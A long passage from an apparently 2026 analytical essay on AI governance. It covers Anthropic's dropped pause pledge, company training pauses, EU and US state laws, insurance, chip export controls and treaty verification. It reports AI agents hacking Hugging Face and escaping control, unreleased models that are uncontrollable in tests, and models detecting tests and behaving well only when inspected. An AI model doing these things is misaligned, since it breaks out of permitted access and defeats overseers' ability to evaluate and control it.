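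On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy, without the promise to pause. It argued that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason that if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

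Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's article, reports that Anthropic's board unanimously approved the new policy, which commits the company to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Semafor describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

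Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when rivals don't pause, so Anthropic dropped it in the situation it was meant for. They also point out that when Anthropic introduced the policy, it wrote of delaying development if needed, with no exception for when rivals carried on. Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy always allowed revisions and included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

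The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports the critics because it predicts that rivals would have slowed down in response to a convincing commitment. Rivals copied the idea of a framework after 2023 but have shown little sign of slowing down. But Anthropic could revise its promise, so the promise was never very convincing, and what happened doesn't properly test the prediction. Anthropic's argument is strongest if rivals would have continued at full speed whatever it did.

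### Pauses and unreleased models

Since then the companies have asked governments to make the slowdown possible. In June 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, called for an international body able to slow frontier development (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

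By early September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced training pauses after incidents involving their AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Both companies said they would work with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, on an outside review. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the July statement. It also quotes a commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped the next pause would come before any "absurd loss of control events".

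The pauses show that the companies can stop after something has gone wrong. The pauses may be less of a sacrifice than they seem, though, because a company can pause training and still sell the models it has finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model to date, on 3 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the release as part of a burst of progress that fuelled a debate inside the company.

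OpenAI's chief scientist joined that debate three days after the release by publishing *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist, and wants governments to make company frameworks mandatory.

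In November, the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use.

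These two dozen people spoke anonymously, and they are too few to show how common their view is among thousands of employees. But Pachocki had already made a similar argument publicly. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which seems right, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face were using unreleased models.

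### What the lobstermen have and the companies lack

Lobstermen near Matinicus can detect an intruder by spotting a strange buoy, but AI companies can't see one another's unreleased models. If companies kept their strongest models internal, rivals and the public would see even less. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because each company has to guess whether the others are holding back.

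Outside inspectors could monitor safety on everyone's behalf, but AI models are harder to inspect than sheep on a common pasture. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model's parameters and training records may not be enough. Pachocki admits that the method OpenAI relies on most, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

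Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and rates voluntary commitments by frontier companies as the weakest in design. Rost did the ratings alone and acknowledges that the comparison can't separate weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems. Even with these limitations, a review by METR that a company requests after an accident provides less oversight than regular inspection.

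Penalties are missing too. AI companies can't cut a rival's lines as fishers can, though they can hire away its staff or criticise it in public. Their own employees may be the best enforcers, because they know what is happening and can resign or speak out. The people who talked to Axios did so partly because they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The companies also cannot close their group to newcomers. The cost of training keeps most would-be competitors out, but the best downloadable models are only months behind the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped for a year, companies outside their agreement could overtake them. A pause of two or three months would carry less risk, especially if the followers learn partly by distilling the leaders' models, because they would then have less to copy.

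A harbour that overfishes loses its own income, but the first victim of OpenAI's escaped agents was another company. Even a disaster large enough to ruin the developers would mostly harm people who had no part in their decisions. Some developers have tried to make up for this by limiting their investors' influence. Agafonow and Pérez concluded that OpenAI's unusual ownership structure had not kept its financial backers from steering its decisions.

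### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that knowingly builds a model in the most capable class has had to report this to the European Commission since August 2025. The Act also obliges the company to evaluate large-scale risks and bring them down. These include loss of control, help with weapons and offensive hacking, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission says it will normally begin with technical discussions and use these powers if those discussions fail.

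The EU AI Office may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

In the United States, California acted first. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and that New York later rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble it. Both laws cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and both put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the laws should cover some models that are never released to the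 public.

The states differ on how quickly developers must report a serious incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, according to the National Law Review. California also protects employees who report safety risks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's deadline as 72 hours. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

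| Law | Enforceable from | Outside check on the developer | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | The Commission can test the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No compulsory audit, but a new state office receives reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
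| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the EU's maximum fine, and Latham & Watkins gives the Illinois dates and penalties. New York had planned fines of up to $10 million and $30 million before it cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. The American fines are much smaller. If releasing a model a month early would bring in an extra $50 million, a $3 million fine wouldn't deter a company even if it were certain to pay it. The EU's power to withdraw a model is probably the strongest deterrent, because it takes away the sales that made hurrying worthwhile.

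The state laws mostly hold companies to promises they write themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" as long as it is honest about the plan and follows it. Companies may change their plans, so a company can be punished for quietly breaking a promise to pause but not for openly dropping it, as Anthropic did. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less.

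Still, legally binding promises are better than unenforceable ones, and an auditor can report that a plan is vague. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override them. In exchange, it would make AI companies owe a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that no state has given itself.

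### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could supply a penalty that doesn't depend on a prosecutor. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when buying insurance makes companies more careful. It can have the opposite effect, because a company that has cover loses less from an accident. But an insurer also has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

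One reason for insurance is that a company can't lose more than it has. If a company has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage but save the company only $50 million, so the company doesn't take it. If an insurer covered the full $100 billion and priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut the company's premium by $500 million, and the company would pay for the precaution.

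Trout also argues that AI companies can free-ride on each other's safety efforts. A serious accident at one company, an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company benefits from its rivals' precautions even if it takes none itself. Companies can also use the results of their rivals' safety research without paying for them. If insurance were voluntary, a company could stay out of the scheme, avoid the premium and still benefit from the better reputation that the members had paid for.

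Trout proposes a law requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover them all. The law would bar a company from relying on an insurer that it alone owns. Members of a mutual would have a direct reason to monitor one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. In Ostrom's terms, the monitors would answer to the users, as they did in the more successful of the two Nepalese forests.

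Premiums would be difficult to set because there is no record of AI catastrophes and because, as Rost's point about tests implies, an insurer's inspectors might not be able to tell a safe model from one that behaves well during inspection. The mutual might be able to pay for a disaster costing tens of billions, but no payout can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills most of them. Insurance therefore suits serious but survivable accidents, and preventing these would probably also prevent some of the worst catastrophes.

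### Can self-regulation mature?

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, who is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory requirements, but it also proposes that the companies start now on shared standards, beginning with how they monitor their models. On a hopeful view, these standards could grow into something like a manor court. The five questions give both sides something to work with:

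| Question | Why self-regulation could mature | Why it may never be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone keep newcomers out? | Training is so expensive that few can enter | Outsiders follow within months, and the leaders can't stop them |
| Can anyone observe use and trace it? | Companies have accepted outside reviewers after incidents | The strongest models stay hidden, and some behave differently in tests |
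| Can anyone make a violator lose something? | A mutual insurer could raise premiums, and staff can leave | No company can penalise a rival |
| Do the rule-makers bear the harm? | An accident at one company would hurt them all | Most victims would be strangers, while the winner keeps the prize |
| How many breaches can the arrangement tolerate? | Small incidents give time to correct mistakes | One careless release could be too many |

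The best precedent for the hopeful view is nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, the American companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates each plant. Their mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The companies accepted this because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

But those companies had little reason to race, since most sold electricity in territories where they had no competitor. Joining the industry required a federal licence, and a regulator could shut down a plant that ignored its inspectors. The Institute developed within a closed group backed by the government, much as Maine's lobster zones did after 1995. Frontier AI developers have no exclusive territories and don't need a federal licence to enter the industry.

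Amodei seems to accept that the companies can't manage the race by themselves. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood, he wrote of the race between AI companies that "the only solution is legislation". In the racing model, each company would like to go more slowly if the others had to as well, and only a law can ensure that they do. This is a simpler explanation for his appeal than those a sceptic might give, which are that such appeals commit companies to nothing until a law passes, or that leading companies would welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

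That makes external enforcement the better choice for decisions that could go catastrophically wrong, such as whether to train or release a model its makers may not be able to control. Company standards could still supply much of the detail, because the companies know their models best. The companies could set up a joint inspectorate before Congress acts, and a later law could make membership compulsory. That law would still bind only companies within reach of the governments that passed it.

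## Competition between states over advanced AI

A law from Congress making every American developer slow down at once would settle the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, could carry on as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

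Companies that don't trust one another can ask their government to bind them all to the same rules, but no authority above governments can do this for them. States face inspectors and penalties only if they agree to them, and a state can usually leave the agreement. The governments in the fur seal treaty kept such an arrangement going for decades, while the whaling nations let each country report its own catches.

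### Who can enter

No treaty stops a state from training whatever AI model it likes, so entry is legally open to every state. But very few can afford it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on more than 500 machines, found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%.

The gap is wider between the largest sites. Epoch AI measures their capacity in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at about 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November 2026) estimates that this is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

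A Google site held the record in August 2024 with 80,000, so Horinger is now about as large as the biggest American site was 27 months earlier. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at that rate, Horinger will by then have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity.

A single site may not account for all of a country's AI training, because a company can spread its training over several sites or rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless chip sellers and cloud companies have to identify their customers.

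Still, this competition differs greatly from Gordon's open fishery, where boats kept arriving until nobody made a profit. Two states can train the most capable models today, and neither can keep the other out. Most other states depend on one of them for the technology.

### Chips as a fence

Advanced AI chips pass through few hands. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments can therefore decide who gets the chips, much as Britain could decide which sealskins reached London's buyers. The United States began restricting exports to China in 2022. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. (Anthropic has an interest here, since the same restrictions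 hold back its Chinese competitors.)

China's own chips don't yet replace the missing ones, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period, so its total output would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

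The US can also loosen the export controls it imposed. In January 2026 its government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a plan that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so three million would provide roughly 37 times Horinger's computing power.

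China can also train AI models without the best chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable, but to use domestic chips at extra cost when they have to.

Export controls on chips become less effective as training gets cheaper, even if no chip gets through. In an early 2025 essay, posted on LessWrong as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1,000 units of computing power to train today and a state has only 70. At that rate, the model would take 250 units after one year and about 63 after two, so the state could build it by then.

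Amodei replied that the leaders get the same savings and spend them on stronger models, so the side with more chips stays ahead. That is right about who leads, but if the worry is that some state will build a system it can't control, staying ahead of that state doesn't help much. In this example, the fence delays the danger by a little under two years. The delay may be shorter in reality. Horinger is more than two years behind the largest American site, yet the best downloadable Chinese model was only six to seven months behind the leaders at hacking.

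### What inspectors would have to check

Several proposals would replace or supplement the fence with an agreement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former politicians launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. As of December 2026, they have not. Another proposal is the international body that Anthropic and OpenAI called for in June 2026.

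The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents.

Any such treaty needs answers to rather different questions, and some are much easier than others:

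| What a state promises | How inspectors could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| To declare its large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, cooling equipment, chip sales | Use many small sites |
| To keep training runs below a limit | Compare the operators' records with power use and the number of chips | Split a run between sites, or log it as ordinary customer traffic |
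| To release only models that pass safety tests | Examine the model itself | Withhold the model, or submit one that behaves well only in tests |
| Not to copy or pass on a dangerous model | Hardly at all | Copy a file |

Checks on large sites already work fairly well from a distance. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images, its cooling equipment and company disclosures. Its computers use 170 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

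A low limit on the computation used in a training run is harder to police than a high one. Suppose each H100 equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Horinger could then finish a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need eight years. But the hidden cluster could finish a run of 10^24 operations in a month, and at Horinger's efficiency it would use about two megawatts, no more than a large hospital might. A high limit is therefore easy to enforce, but it becomes less effective as training needs less computation. A low limit would stay effective for longer, but a state could break it with chips in a warehouse. The draft treaty would address this by tracking nearly all the chips and restricting research into training methods that need less computation.

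### The case that agreement is out of reach

Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China can accept enforceable rules at present. The United States has no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, which it currently prefers not to do. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

China's objection applies much more to the third row of the table than to the first two. An inspector who counts chips and reads electricity meters learns little about how a model works. This suggests a limit on computing power would be easier to negotiate than a duty to build safe models, although computing power is only an indirect measure of danger.

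In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) judges AI a harder case than the successful arms control agreements on most of eight dimensions. Dasdan also ranks governing AI breakthroughs above climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how hard cooperation is. Dasdan assigned the scores behind the index, so the ranking is an informed opinion.

Dasdan's treatment of repeated games is more useful because it shows what an agreement depends on. In an invented example, two states each earn 10 a year if both hold back and 4 if both race. A state that races in secret while the other holds back earns 18. Each threatens to race permanently if it catches the other cheating. If cheating takes a year to discover, the cheater gains 8 in that year and loses 6 in every later year, compared with holding back. Holding back is then better for a state that values next year's income at 57% or more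 of this year's. If cheating takes two years to discover, the figure rises to 76%. Faster detection therefore makes agreement possible between less patient governments.

The threat of punishment fails to deter cheating if cheating can win something permanent. A state that values each year at 90% of the one before values the whole agreement at 100, so it would cheat for a secret prize worth more than that, even if punishment were certain. Many officials describe superintelligence as such a prize. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News. But if both governments believed that neither could control the winning system, there would be no prize to cheat for, and the agreement would be much easier to keep. The likelihood of a treaty depends heavily on what each government believes about losing control, and Dasdan's scores can't show what those beliefs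 are.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on deterrence instead of a treaty. They expected each power to deter the others by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to a decisive lead. This would not require the powers to agree, but each would still have to see what the others are building, and a mistaken guess could start a war.

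### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would use a new dialogue to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

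Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has to let anyone check whether it complies, and neither has agreed to slow AI training.

The dialogue is still worth having because an alarming result in one country is more likely to persuade people in the other if both sides use the same tests. Governments that have heard about the same accidents may also come closer to agreeing on how dangerous the technology is.

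Meanwhile, the United States is building a coalition without China. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticises a November declaration in which the United States and nine partners promised to coordinate on sensitive technologies and supply chains. Their initiative, Pax Silica, could make it harder for a buyer refused chips by one member to get them from another. But excluding China gives it no reason to accept limits. The fur seal treaty also closed its markets to outsiders, but the two countries that gave up sealing at sea were members and received part of the harvest.

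The United States could use chip sales as an incentive for China to accept inspections. It could sell China a fixed number each year on condition that inspectors see where the chips go and how much training they are used for. If it sells them without conditions, it loses the chance to trade them for inspections.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for an agreement on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for this "Manchester Compact":

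- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the 30 November announcement, Burnham named no inspectorate or penalty, and didn't say who would appoint the experts, whether they could enter a laboratory that refused them, or what would happen to a country whose companies hid an accident. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its testing expertise to other countries. The institute currently relies on companies' permission to test their models. The G20 could hardly provide inspection or enforcement, since it has no permanent staff, decides by consensus and cannot bind its members.

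Britain also has no general AI law to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. This avoids burdening only British companies, but it means Britain is asking other states to accept duties it hasn't yet imposed at home.

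Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports using the presidency for this purpose but says the plan needs both the United States and China. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be easier to assemble, but if either power stayed out, the compact would not cover a country that can build the most dangerous systems.

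The G20's members have signed *The AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026), which is mainly about productivity, industry and jobs.

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) is more hopeful about soft agreements. The paper draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, and the bodies had similar priorities even where their methods differed. The OECD's AI principles had no legal force when its members adopted them in 2019, but by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline. Turbov thinks agreements that grow out of shared problems last longer than negotiated bargains.

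This is plausible for the subjects in Turbov's sample, such as data protection, effects on work, and accountability for decisions. A country that handles these badly mostly harms its own citizens, and other countries can improve without it. It is much less reassuring about loss of control, where one country's failure could hurt everyone. The Manchester Compact could follow the OECD's path and produce common reporting rules that later treaties make binding, if there is time.

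### A request to stop looking

A dispute in December 2026 tested how far one government can contain a dangerous discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and helps protect America's, had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

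On 5 December the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* but announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for disclosing weaknesses carefully but against slowing the research. In her view, nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

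The strength of this argument depends on how many foreign groups are looking for the same weakness and how likely each is to find it. Suppose five groups each have an independent 10% chance per year of finding it, and the world needs five years to replace the faulty method. The chance that none of them finds it in time is 0.9^25, or about 7%, so a pause would leave American defenders ignorant of a flaw that somebody else will almost certainly know about. With one foreign group and a 2% chance per year, nobody finds it in time in 90% of cases, and a pause looks much more sensible. The limited evidence favours Goldwasser, because downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

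Her argument applies less to keeping the details secret for a while. Someone who already has the details of a weakness can use it sooner than someone who still has to find it, so the companies' choice to restrict access but continue the work seems the better one. A drawback is that outside cryptographers can't help repair a flaw they haven't seen.

The NSA also has mixed interests. It may lose a way of reading foreign messages when everyone repairs a weakness, but if nobody does, banks and hospitals elsewhere bear the risk. The dispute is a bad sign for treaty clauses that restrict research, because searching for a flaw in a cipher needs no special building and looks from outside like any other computing. If one government can't easily make two companies on its own territory stop, inspectors would find it even harder to confirm that laboratories in a rival country had stopped.

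### The closest precedent

The law lets any state enter the competition over advanced AI, but this competition does better on some of the five questions than that suggests. The countries that make the chips can keep most newcomers out for some years, though they cannot keep out the two leaders. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but outsiders cannot see what a model can do or where its copies are.

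Even without a court, the United States and China could each penalize the other for breaking an agreement on AI. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and the United States could restrict exports of chips. Both countries already use these measures in ordinary trade disputes, though, which makes them a weaker deterrent.

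Governments bear more of the harm than companies do, because they are responsible for whole populations and no border would stop an uncontrolled system. But they aren't responsible for foreigners, and a leader who expects to win the competition may accept a risk for everyone. For loss of control, the world can tolerate few breaches, and possibly none.

Competition between states over AI is often compared with the Cold War space race, which led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott argues that the comparison fails because reaching orbit or the moon was a clear milestone, while AI improves continuously and has no agreed endpoint.

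The fur seal treaty is a closer match because it involved a handful of governments, a resource that none of them could protect alone, and a trade that passed through one place. So far, AI has nothing like the skins that gave Canada and Japan a reason to keep the agreement.

The seal agreement had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Officials could count the seals on their breeding islands, and secret hunting reduced their number, whereas secretly copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged. The London market also kept its control of the sealskin trade, but chipmakers lose some of their control over AI each time someone finds a cheaper way to train models. The four governments signed only after the herd had collapsed, when enough seals remained for it to recover. Chatham House thinks that durable rules for AI may likewise come only after a crisis, but a crisis with an uncontrolled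 system might leave no one able to agree on them.
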